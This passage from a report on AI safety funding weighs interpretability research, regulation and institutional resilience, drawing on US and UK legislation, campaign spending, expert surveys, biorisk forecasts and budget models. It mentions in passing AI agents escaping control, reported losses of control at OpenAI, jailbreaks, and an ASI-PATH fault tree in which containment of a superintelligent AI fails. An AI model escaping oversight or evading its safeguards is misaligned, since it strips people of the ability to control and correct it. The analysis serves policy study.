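The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its original text would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November, Trahan published an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

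Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, the Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. A federal law before 2029 therefore almost certainly needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

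### What campaign money bought

Two political networks with money from the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Public First supports stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei. By its own count it spent more than $63 million, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

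Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These results are weak evidence about influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the industry groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in a Manhattan primary. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending from the two sides combined. Bores lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In Florida the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. An allied group spent $4.8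 million on a South Carolina Senate race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and its candidate lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Voters seem to have limited what this money could do. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would harm society more than help it. But blocking a law is still much easier than passing one. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of getting through each of four stages: a House committee, the full House, the Senate and the president's signature. Its chance of becoming law is 24%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to 34%, while opponents who make one stage impossible kill the bill. This is one reason to doubt that safety-minded donors can get a law passed just by matching the industry's spending.

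### What a charity may pay for

Most philanthropic money in AI safety can't go into elections, because American charities may not support or oppose candidates. They may lobby for bills, within limits. Many choose a fixed scale under which a charity that spends $2 million a year can use up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. At most a quarter of that can pay for urging the public to contact legislators. The scale caps total lobbying at $1 million a year, however large the charity is.

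US private foundations owe a tax on any money they spend on lobbying. They can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they don't earmark the grant for lobbying. Comments on an agency's proposed rules don't count as lobbying, so a foundation could pay lawyers to comment on rules proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. Charities in England and Wales have no percentage limit on campaigning for a change in the law, but the campaign must serve their charitable purpose and they can't support a political party.

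A donor who wants to do more can fund a different kind of non-profit, which may lobby without limit but offers no tax deduction. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to one associated with Public First, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. The hypothetical foundation's policy work will mostly be research, drafting and advice, which can improve a bill but have limited power to get it passed.

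### An accord without penalties

When a law can't pass, governments can ask companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check the safeguards, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

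The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so a company can choose an undemanding auditor or method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. They are to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

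Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor found. The accord could still be useful if it leads companies to try audits before a legislature requires them. Its text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the accord could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing. The first audit reports, if the companies publish them, should help show which is happening.

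### British testers without British powers

Britain has a larger testing institute than the United States, but as of early December 2026 it had no bill on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what is missing, including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

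The measures the government did announce that month were mostly about resilience. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government would strengthen its own cyber defences, set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider changes to a bill on the security of essential services. A government can do most of this without fighting AI companies, which is presumably part of the appeal.

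Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, proposing an international "Manchester compact" on AI that would include incident reporting and independent checks on developers. He wants leaders of the world's largest economies to sign it in November 2027, but each country would still have to pass its own laws. Earlier in November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports. Even if the compact is signed on schedule, such an attack might come before the laws are passed.

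Another tester at the British institute is worth less while developers can refuse access or ignore the results. If a bill changed that, the institute's existing staff would immediately become more valuable, so the case for paying to keep them together depends partly on the chance of future legislation.

### The case for muddling through

The best-known defence of partial measures is *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), in which the political economist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In the first, officials settle their aims, list every option, predict the consequences of each and choose the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complicated problems, because officials lack the time and knowledge, and people disagree about the aims. He thought officials actually used the second, in which they compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy,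 try one, and adjust it when they see the results.

This method lets people agree on a step while disagreeing about its purpose. In Lindblom's example, liberals supported expanding old-age insurance in the United States to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives supported it to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. AI audits have a similar coalition. Amodei and Trump both signed an accord that promises outside audits, although Amodei wants to slow the development of the most advanced models and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. They probably wouldn't have signed it if they had first had to agree on how dangerous AI is.

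Small steps also make it easier to learn what works. A small change resembles things officials have already tried, so they can predict its effects better, and if they are wrong, the mistake is usually small enough to undo. American states can also try different versions at once. If Illinois's audits turn out to be expensive and useless, New York can leave them out. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" in remarks reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

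Lindblom admitted that muddling through can miss an excellent policy because no series of small steps leads to it. In 1964 Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli policy scholar, made the more damaging criticism that the method works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes much. Hospital security comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since attackers are faster than before but offline backups still work. Loss of control over advanced AI doesn't meet them, because the systems keep changing and nobody has a satisfactory policy to start from.

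Lindblom replied in 1979 that small steps need not be slow. A quick series of them can change more than a big reform once in a generation, because each step meets less resistance. That is a good answer if legislators can take the steps quickly enough.

### Can anyone see the error in time?

Learning from mistakes requires knowing about them. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control came out only because California's attorney general was investigating, and Australia's government learned of the access to its Medicare portal 12 weeks late. Incident reporting is therefore a particularly good first step, because it provides the information needed to judge every later step.

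Legislators also need time to act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the July attack on Hugging Face exposed its narrow definition of a reportable loss of control. If California fixed the definition with an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would take effect in January 2028, 18 months after the attack. The state could go through that cycle six times in a dangerous period of ten years, but only once if the period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's reference case. Fiefia likewise said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, which he opposes.

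A legislature can shorten the cycle by deciding in advance what happens after a failure. For example, a law could let a regulator suspend internal testing at a company whose agents escape twice in six months. The regulator could then act within days. That law would be harder to pass than one that only required reporting, but easier than a general approval system, because it would affect only companies whose agents had already escaped.

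None of this helps with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights or permanently losing control of an AI system. The argument for small steps is therefore much weaker for these mistakes than for hospital security or reporting rules.

### Pace it, stop it or leave it alone

People who think gradual measures are enough usually expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this position most fully in their view of AI as a normal technology. On their view, the July attack is an alarming but ordinary security failure, of the kind that led earlier industries to adopt better practices. This is a reasonable reading of the incidents so far, since society has survived all of them, but it depends on future failures giving a similar warning before they become catastrophic.

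Amodei wants more time to correct problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, also calls for development to be paced. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that include risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

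Pacing fits Lindblom's method well. If models that would have arrived in 18 months took three years, California would have two chances to correct its law before they came. But getting everyone to slow down is difficult. Companies that agree among themselves to delay products may break competition law, and a leading company would benefit from rules that stop others from catching up. Trump, who says "whoever wins super intelligence wins", has little reason to accept a limit that China might ignore.

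Supporters of a halt think extra time is not enough. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get no second try at controlling a system much smarter than they are. If they are right, a policy that relies on learning from failure can't work, however quickly legislators act.

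A halt could be worth pursuing even if, as critics usually object, it has almost no chance of adoption. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, while a reporting law would cut it by 0.01 points and has a 60% chance. The expected reductions are nearly equal, at 0.005 and 0.006 points. Doubling either guess about the halt would raise its expected reduction to 0.01 points, well above the law's. A better objection is that a badly enforced halt could move development to whoever cheats, in which case it might not reduce the risk.

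At the other end, some think binding rules on developers are premature. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard and says that inconsistent state laws could drive small firms out of some states. For example, he says some states require age checks but restrict the personal data a company would need to do them. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

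Schruers has a good point about broad laws that cover many ordinary uses of AI, but it is much weaker against laws like SB 53, which exempt small firms from their heaviest duties. A more general argument for waiting is that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, and Colorado's retreat suggests that legislators can get a first attempt wrong. But waiting works only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. A reporting law is one of the few cheap ways to find out whether stricter rules are needed, so people who oppose one as premature are also opposing the collection of that evidence.

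### Stepping stones and dead ends

California offers some evidence that small steps lead to larger ones. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Its author, Scott Wiener, introduced the milder SB 53 the next year, and it passed. New York then adopted a similar law, Illinois added the yearly audits that had failed in California two years earlier, and Wiener has now won a seat in Congress. Public opinion was also turning against AI companies over this period, so these changes can't all be credited to SB 53.

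Passing a weak law can also make a strong one less likely, because legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI and voters may lose interest. In the table's example, the weak law is worth $40 million a year once it passes and the strong one $150 million, after allowing for survival. Suppose the strong bill could return two years later with a 60% chance of passing, making it worth $90 million a year in expectation. Counting only the years after that, passing the weak law now would be a mistake if it cut the strong bill's chance below about 45%. If that chance were only 30% to begin with, the weak law would be a mistake only if it cut it below about 5%. So it makes sense to accept a weak law when a strong one is unlikely, and to be more careful when a disaster or an election has made a strong one realistic.

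Whether a federal law lets states go further can matter more than how strict it is. The FRONTIER Act's original text would have set modest federal requirements and stopped states from adding new duties in the areas where they have made the most progress. Trahan's version would set a minimum that states could exceed. An advocate could reasonably accept a federal law with weak audits if Illinois could still improve on them, but oppose one with better audits if it barred states from requiring more.

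## What evidence is there for ranking the three?

No published study appears to have measured, on one scale, how much risk a dollar removes when spent on interpretability research, regulation or institutional resilience. Funders who want to compare the three have to rely on organised opinion, such as scores, surveys, forecasts or models with guessed inputs, or on their own staff's judgement. These methods can help a funder choose between two laboratories or two biosecurity measures, but they are much less useful for choosing between a laboratory and a regulator.

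### Multiplying three scores

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give money away, often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its exact form, the method splits the value of a donation into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage rise in funding) × (percentage rise in funding / extra dollars)

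The three factors in the equation are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Their shared terms cancel, so the equation is true of any problem. But nobody can measure importance or tractability for AI risk, so people usually score each factor out of ten and multiply the scores. The scores below are invented.

| Strategy | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product | Product if every score is one point lower or higher |
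|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | 56 to 216 |
| Regulation | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 | 72 to 240 |
| Institutional resilience | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 | 80 to 252 |

When the scores are multiplied, resilience ranks first and interpretability last. If a second scorer gives interpretability a 4 for tractability instead of a 3, its product rises to 160 and it ranks first. A one-point difference matters most when the score is low, because adding a point to a 3 raises the product by a third, while adding a point to an 8 raises it by an eighth.

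Neglectedness depends only on how much other people spend, but the score changes with what counts as spending. If a country's hospitals spend $2 billion a year on computer security, including $5 million specifically on defending against AI-enabled attacks, a $1 million grant raises the larger figure by 0.05% and the smaller one by 20%, a 400-fold difference. In the exact formula, the other two factors would change to compensate, but people who score each factor separately may not make that adjustment.

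### What technical experts preferred

The most detailed attempt to rank AI safety research comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded, each rating only the areas in fields they knew.

Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings together and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

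Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow ranked first, followed by testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Interpretability areas ranged from near the top to well down the list.

| Interpretability area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
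| Eliciting knowledge that a model holds but does not state | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| How a model's internals develop during training | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 | 50 |
| Theory of how models represent concepts | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 |
| Analysing features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Survey respondents thought testing whether existing tools work was more worthwhile than doing more detailed reverse-engineering. The later experiments with planted flaws mostly support that preference. A laboratory could reasonably use the survey to choose its first project, though the ratings predate the Jacobian lens and need updating.

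The exact ranks mean little because only six to eight people rated each area in the table. Allowing for typical sampling error, the top area in the table could rank anywhere from about 6th to 18th, and the analysis of features and circuits from about 40th to 73rd. The survey's overall winner had only three ratings for importance, all 5s, and would have come sixth if one had been a 3.

Besides sampling error, the survey has the problem that some respondents were probably rating their own work, because O'Brien and colleagues did much of their recruiting by inviting researchers who had written important papers in each area. This is impossible to check because the survey was anonymous.

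Multiplying the averages can hide a disagreement that matters to a funder. Suppose two experts rate two areas. For the first area, one expert gives 5 for both importance and tractability, and the other gives 1 for both. For the second, one gives 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and the other gives the reverse. All the averages are 3, so both areas score 9. But one expert thinks the first area is both important and tractable, while neither thinks that of the second. Multiplying each expert's own ratings before averaging gives 13 for the first area and 5 for the second. This could matter for features and circuits, which had the second-highest disagreement among respondents.

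The scale also measures how strongly people agree with a statement, not how much harm they think the work would prevent. Controlling access to a model's weights ranked 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. It would tie with the interpretability area that ranked 13th if each extra point of importance meant ten times as much harm prevented and each extra point of tractability meant twice as much progress.

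For a choice between the three strategies, the omissions matter more than any of this. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance. Their list did include four technical areas under accountability, including tools for auditing and automated legal compliance, but too few people rated them. The security items cover the protection of AI systems and data centres, not hospitals or disease surveillance. Interpretability's rank of 13th or 60th therefore doesn't show how it compares with regulation or institutional resilience.

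### Forecasting an epidemic

Forecasts have an advantage over scores because their unit, the probability of a defined event by a given date, has a clear meaning. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would be in 2028, and how their answers would change under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these figures for the median expert.

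| Condition | Risk in 2028 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4 |

The safeguards on models would keep the weights of the most capable ones private and prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Suppliers in major economies would be legally required to carry out DNA screening. Together these measures would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which means at least 850 fewer deaths a year on average.

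This is the closest to a direct estimate for any of the strategies, and it supports a mixture of regulation and resilience. Interpretability could contribute only indirectly, perhaps through better ways to detect jailbreaks. But the 0.4% is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much AI companies and DNA suppliers would each contribute. It also applies only if AI has already made influenza easy to produce. A funder would still need to know how likely that is, what the measures would cost, and how likely its grant would be to help bring them about.

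The figures are also judgments, since nobody has observed 2028 with and without the safeguards. A forecaster who imagines a world with compulsory screening may assume that its governments are more careful in other ways, or that a recent scare persuaded them to act. Part of the difference between 1.25% and 0.4% could then reflect those assumptions rather than the effect of the safeguards.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The median expert had said that this would raise the risk for 2028 fivefold, to about 1.5%. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) used this increase to argue for more donations.

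A different panel, surveyed after o3's result, put the risk much lower. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, even though that definition covers more events than the earlier one. This suggests that the 1.5% was a poor guide to what informed people would believe once the condition was met, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the panels differ. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a cost-effectiveness estimate that uses only the median leaves out most of the disagreement.

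The same 77 people also predicted the result of a randomised trial, so their judgment can be checked against a measured effect. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

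Virologists made the worst predictions, with medians of 30% and 40%, and generalist forecasters made the best, with medians of about 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so this ordering may not be reliable, but a funder should hesitate to assume that knowing virology makes someone good at predicting what AI will do for amateurs.

Only about nine people completed all the tasks, so the trial can't rule out that AI raised the success rate by several percentage points, but its results are hard to reconcile with the 15-point rise that the median forecaster expected. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

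After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected the risk to roughly double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Parry and colleagues therefore identify a measurement that would change the risk estimate and roughly how much it would change, which is more useful to funders than another estimate.

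### Drawing the path to catastrophe

People who build an explicit model have to say how an intervention prevents harm. Barrett and Baum (2016) built one called ASI-PATH in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, for example in a nuclear power station.

The top of the tree is a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. It can happen only if six conditions all hold. Repeated self-improvement must be able to produce such an AI, and somebody must build the AI that starts the process. Attempts to contain it must fail, and so must attempts to give it safe goals. It must not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

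Each condition is simply true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought many of the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The model therefore gives no figure for cost-effectiveness. If someone did supply probabilities, the risk would be

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the probability of one condition, given that the earlier ones hold. Six probabilities of 50% produce a risk of 1.6%, while six of 90% produce 53%. That is a huge range, but a funder may not need to settle it in order to compare two programmes. Reducing any one of the six probabilities by a tenth reduces the whole risk by a tenth, whatever the other five are. If a review board that can block dangerous projects and a safety research programme cost the same, the funder needs to know only which would reduce its own condition by the larger proportion.

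This shortcut fails if a programme changes more than one condition. If safety research makes the failure of safe goals 10% less likely but also makes it 10% more likely that somebody builds the dangerous AI, the risk falls by only 1%. The shortcut also fails if there are several ways to meet a condition. If two countries each have an independent 30% chance of building such an AI, the chance that at least one does is 51%. A rule that stops one of them lowers that to 30%, the other country's chance.

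ASI-PATH can't compare all three strategies. Its review boards resemble regulation, and its research into safe goals could include interpretability. But Barrett and Baum don't model containment by the rest of society as an intervention, so most of institutional resilience is missing. The model's fault tree also leaves out an attack on a hospital that falls short of a global catastrophe.

Charity evaluators have a much easier job in global health than in AI safety. GiveWell, the best known, can start from trials of things like bed nets and estimate how many deaths a donation prevents. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recommends GiveWell in the organization's suggestions for individual donors, partly for its "exhaustive public writeups".

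Attempts to rank AI safety work have mostly just sorted organisations by how they hope to reduce risk and listed which of them want donations. An evaluator can count citations, press mentions or meetings with legislators, but nobody knows how any of these relates to the probability of a catastrophe. Outside donors often know little about a project beyond what its appeal for money says and that the big funders haven't paid for it. The lack of funding could mean that the project is weak, or that nobody at those funders has looked at it.

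### A price for 1% of the risk

A table giving each strategy's "cost per 1% of risk reduced" might seem to avoid these difficulties, and the figures are easy to produce. For the model-internals laboratory, someone could estimate the reduction by multiplying the chance of producing a useful tool, the chance that developers use it and the share of the risk it would then remove.

An optimist might put these at 20%, 50% and 1%, so that $6 million removes 0.1% of the risk. A pessimist might put them at 2%, 5% and 0.1%, so that the same money removes 0.0001%. At these rates, removing 1% of the risk would cost $60 million by the optimist's estimates and $60 billion by the pessimist's. Each input differs by a factor of ten, so the results differ by a factor of 1,000, and no existing experiment rules out either set of estimates. Scaling up adds another error, because the tenth laboratory would probably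 achieve less than the first.

"1% of risk" is also ambiguous. If the risk of a catastrophe is 5%, reducing it by 1% of its current level takes it to 4.95%, while reducing it by one percentage point takes it to 4%, a reduction 20 times as large.

A funder should reject such a table unless every entry can be traced to its inputs. These include the harm in question, its starting probability and who estimated it, how much the programme would lower that probability, and what would have happened without the money. Shulman and Thornley's calculation meets this standard, even though its central input is a thought experiment. Jones's does too, although it openly assumes how effective spending is. Readers can find the guess, replace it with their own and see how the result changes. They can't do that with a bare figure of $60 million, and its precision may lead them to think it was measured.

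### Grants without a scoring sheet

In practice, a small number of grantmakers use their own judgment to allocate most of the money. Critics say that the main AI safety funders assess applications too informally, with no published criteria. Many conventional funders publish their criteria and the points each is worth in advance, then have a panel score the applications. Critics also point out that few people who make AI safety grants have worked as grantmakers anywhere else. Some of these critics have a grievance because the funders rejected their applications, but they could still be right.

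Their best argument is that AI safety funders get little feedback on their choices. A malaria funder who chooses badly will eventually see it in the number of deaths, but an AI safety funder may never find out whether a policy paper or an interpretability tool lowered the risk of a catastrophe. Experience alone therefore won't correct a preference for, say, researchers over campaigners, though written criteria would at least make that preference visible.

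Funders have reasons for relying on judgment. Coefficient Giving's leaflet for donors, *Custom grant portfolios*, describes its recommendations as "our best judgment" and says they draw on its assessment of hundreds of opportunities a year. Someone who has seen that many proposals may well notice problems that a scoring sheet would miss.

A scoring sheet also works best when many applicants answer the same call. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving says it has moved towards finding people to fill gaps for which it received no good applications. This takes much more staff time per dollar, so Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals to free up time. A published scoring sheet is little help when the funder is trying to persuade someone to start a new organisation.

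A points system would still involve guesswork. Somebody would have to decide whether a new detector deserves 10 points or 30, and the result would be as sensitive to that choice as the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is to the estimates behind it. The sensible version of the critics' proposal therefore lets grantmakers overrule the points if they write down why.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for not recording the reasons for grants. If Coefficient Giving made 200 AI safety grants in a year, averaging $5 million each, and spent two extra days explaining each one, the work would take 400 days, or less than two full-time jobs in a team of 75. Some explanations would have to stay private because they concern individuals or political tactics, but they could still help the next grantmaker.

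A funder could also record predictions that someone can check within a year or two. Before paying the model-internals laboratory, for instance, a grantmaker might write that the laboratory's tool has a 40% chance of beating ordinary chat in an independent auditing game. After 50 such predictions, the funder would know whether the things its grantmaker calls 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. That would give it some evidence about whether to trust the grantmaker's judgment, though it wouldn't show how much risk the grants had removed.

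### Two to five times as good as what?

Coefficient Giving quantified one of these judgments in October 2025, when it wrote that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. "Marginal" means that the comparison is with the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures still makes, rather than its average ones.

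Coefficient Giving presents the figure as a belief and gives four reasons for it, but no calculation. The most convincing reason is that Good Ventures declines some outstanding opportunities, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. If Good Ventures won't fund a group for reasons unrelated to how much good it does, that group could easily be better than Good Ventures' marginal grant.

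Policy groups also benefit from having several funders, because people judge them by who pays them. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar. That sounds as if it doubles the value of a donation, but the second dollar would otherwise have gone to something else. If a dollar does v times as much good at this group as at Good Ventures' margin, the outside donor's contribution is worth

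2v − 1

because two dollars reach the group and Good Ventures gives up one marginal dollar elsewhere. When v is 1, the result is also 1, and the matching adds nothing. To reach the claimed range of 2 to 5, the group itself has to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant. Matching magnifies a good choice of grantee but can't replace one.

The other two reasons give the number less support. Coefficient Giving says that independent funders can correct its blind spots, and admits that it was slow to expand technical safety grants. This is a good reason to want independent funders, but a weaker reason to expect better results from a donor who follows Coefficient Giving's own recommendations. It also argues that the whole field has too little money, and estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. But a shortage across the field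 would make Good Ventures' marginal grants very valuable too, so it doesn't explain why an outsider's would be several times better.

Coefficient Giving also has an interest in attracting donors. Since it made the claim, its own AI commitments have roughly tripled and other large funders have arrived, so some of the best neglected opportunities may be gone. The hypothetical foundation could still ask for its advice. For each recommended grant, the foundation should ask why Good Ventures isn't paying, how much of the estimated advantage depends on matching, and what verifiable result Coefficient Giving expects from the grantee and by what date.

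## How should a fixed budget be split?

Money spent on one strategy changes what money spent on the others can achieve. A funder who scores interpretability, regulation and resilience separately and then funds the highest scorers can therefore end up with a poor combination. The example used throughout this section, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how this happens.

### A detector, a rule and a response programme

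There is a 10% chance that attackers will use AI this year to cause a loss of 100 units ($10 million each), so the expected loss is 10 units. The model-internals laboratory could build a detector that halves the chance of an attack wherever developers use it. Developers would voluntarily use it on models that account for 20% of the risk, and a rule requiring its use would raise that share to 80%. The hospitals' response programme would cut the damage from any attack by 10%.

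If the foundation pays only for the detector, a fifth of the expected loss falls by half, from 2 units to 1, so the total drops from 10 units to 9. Paying only for the rule changes nothing, because developers have no detector to use. If the foundation pays for both, four-fifths of the expected loss falls by half, from 8 units to 4, so the total drops to 6. Adding the response programme cuts the remaining loss by a tenth, to 5.4.

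| Programmes in place | Expected loss if people can recover | Expected loss if the damage is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Rule | 10 | 10 |
| Detector | 9 | 9 |
| Response programme | 9 | 10 |
| Detector and response programme | 8.1 | 9 |
| Detector and rule | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 5.4 | 6 |

The detector and the rule make each other more valuable. The detector alone saves 1 unit and the rule alone saves nothing, but together they save 4. They also make the response programme less valuable, because they leave fewer attacks to respond to. The programme saves 1 unit on its own but only 0.6 when added to the other two.

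If each programme costs $3 million, the foundation can afford two of them with its $6 million. The detector and the response programme would each save 1 unit on their own, and the rule alone would save nothing. If the foundation judged the programmes one at a time, it would therefore fund the detector and the response programme, which together save 1.9 units. Funding the detector and the rule instead would save 4 units.

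Claims of credit become unreliable for the same reason. If one funder paid for the detector and another for the rule, the first could truthfully say that the expected loss would have been 4 units higher without its grant, and the second could truthfully say 3. Those claims add up to 7 units, but the two grants together saved only 4.

A grant for policy work only raises the chance that a rule will pass. If the rule would otherwise have no chance, the foundation should choose policy work over the response programme only if $3 million raises that chance by at least 30 percentage points. The highest of the invented figures used earlier for policy work, 5 points per million, gives only 15. The foundation would do better to look for a place where a suitable rule is already in force, because the detector and the response programme together would save 4.6 units there. But today's laws mainly require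 plans, reports and evaluations, and a developer can meet those requirements without using any particular detector.

### Cutting the chance or cutting the damage

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called spending that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and spending that lowers its size "self-insurance", though no insurer is involved. The detector and the rule are self-protection, while offline backups are self-insurance.

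This distinction does not correspond to the three strategies. DNA screening counts as institutional resilience, but it works by making an attack less likely. Some measures reduce both the probability of harm and the damage. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives the example of good brakes, which make a car accident less likely and less severe. A funder should therefore ask how a programme affects both probability and damage before judging how it will interact with the rest of the budget.

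Costs interact as well as benefits. Chong (2026, *Strategic Risk Reduction*) points out that preventing cyberattacks and recovering from them can compete for the same staff and budget, which makes each more expensive as the other grows. They can also share set-up costs. A hospital needs a list of all its machines both to patch them and to back them up. If the list costs $300,000, and patching and backups cost another $600,000 each, a hospital that does both with one list pays $1.5 million. Making a separate list for each project would bring the total to $1.8 million. That saving might justify buying backups even after better patching has made them less valuable.

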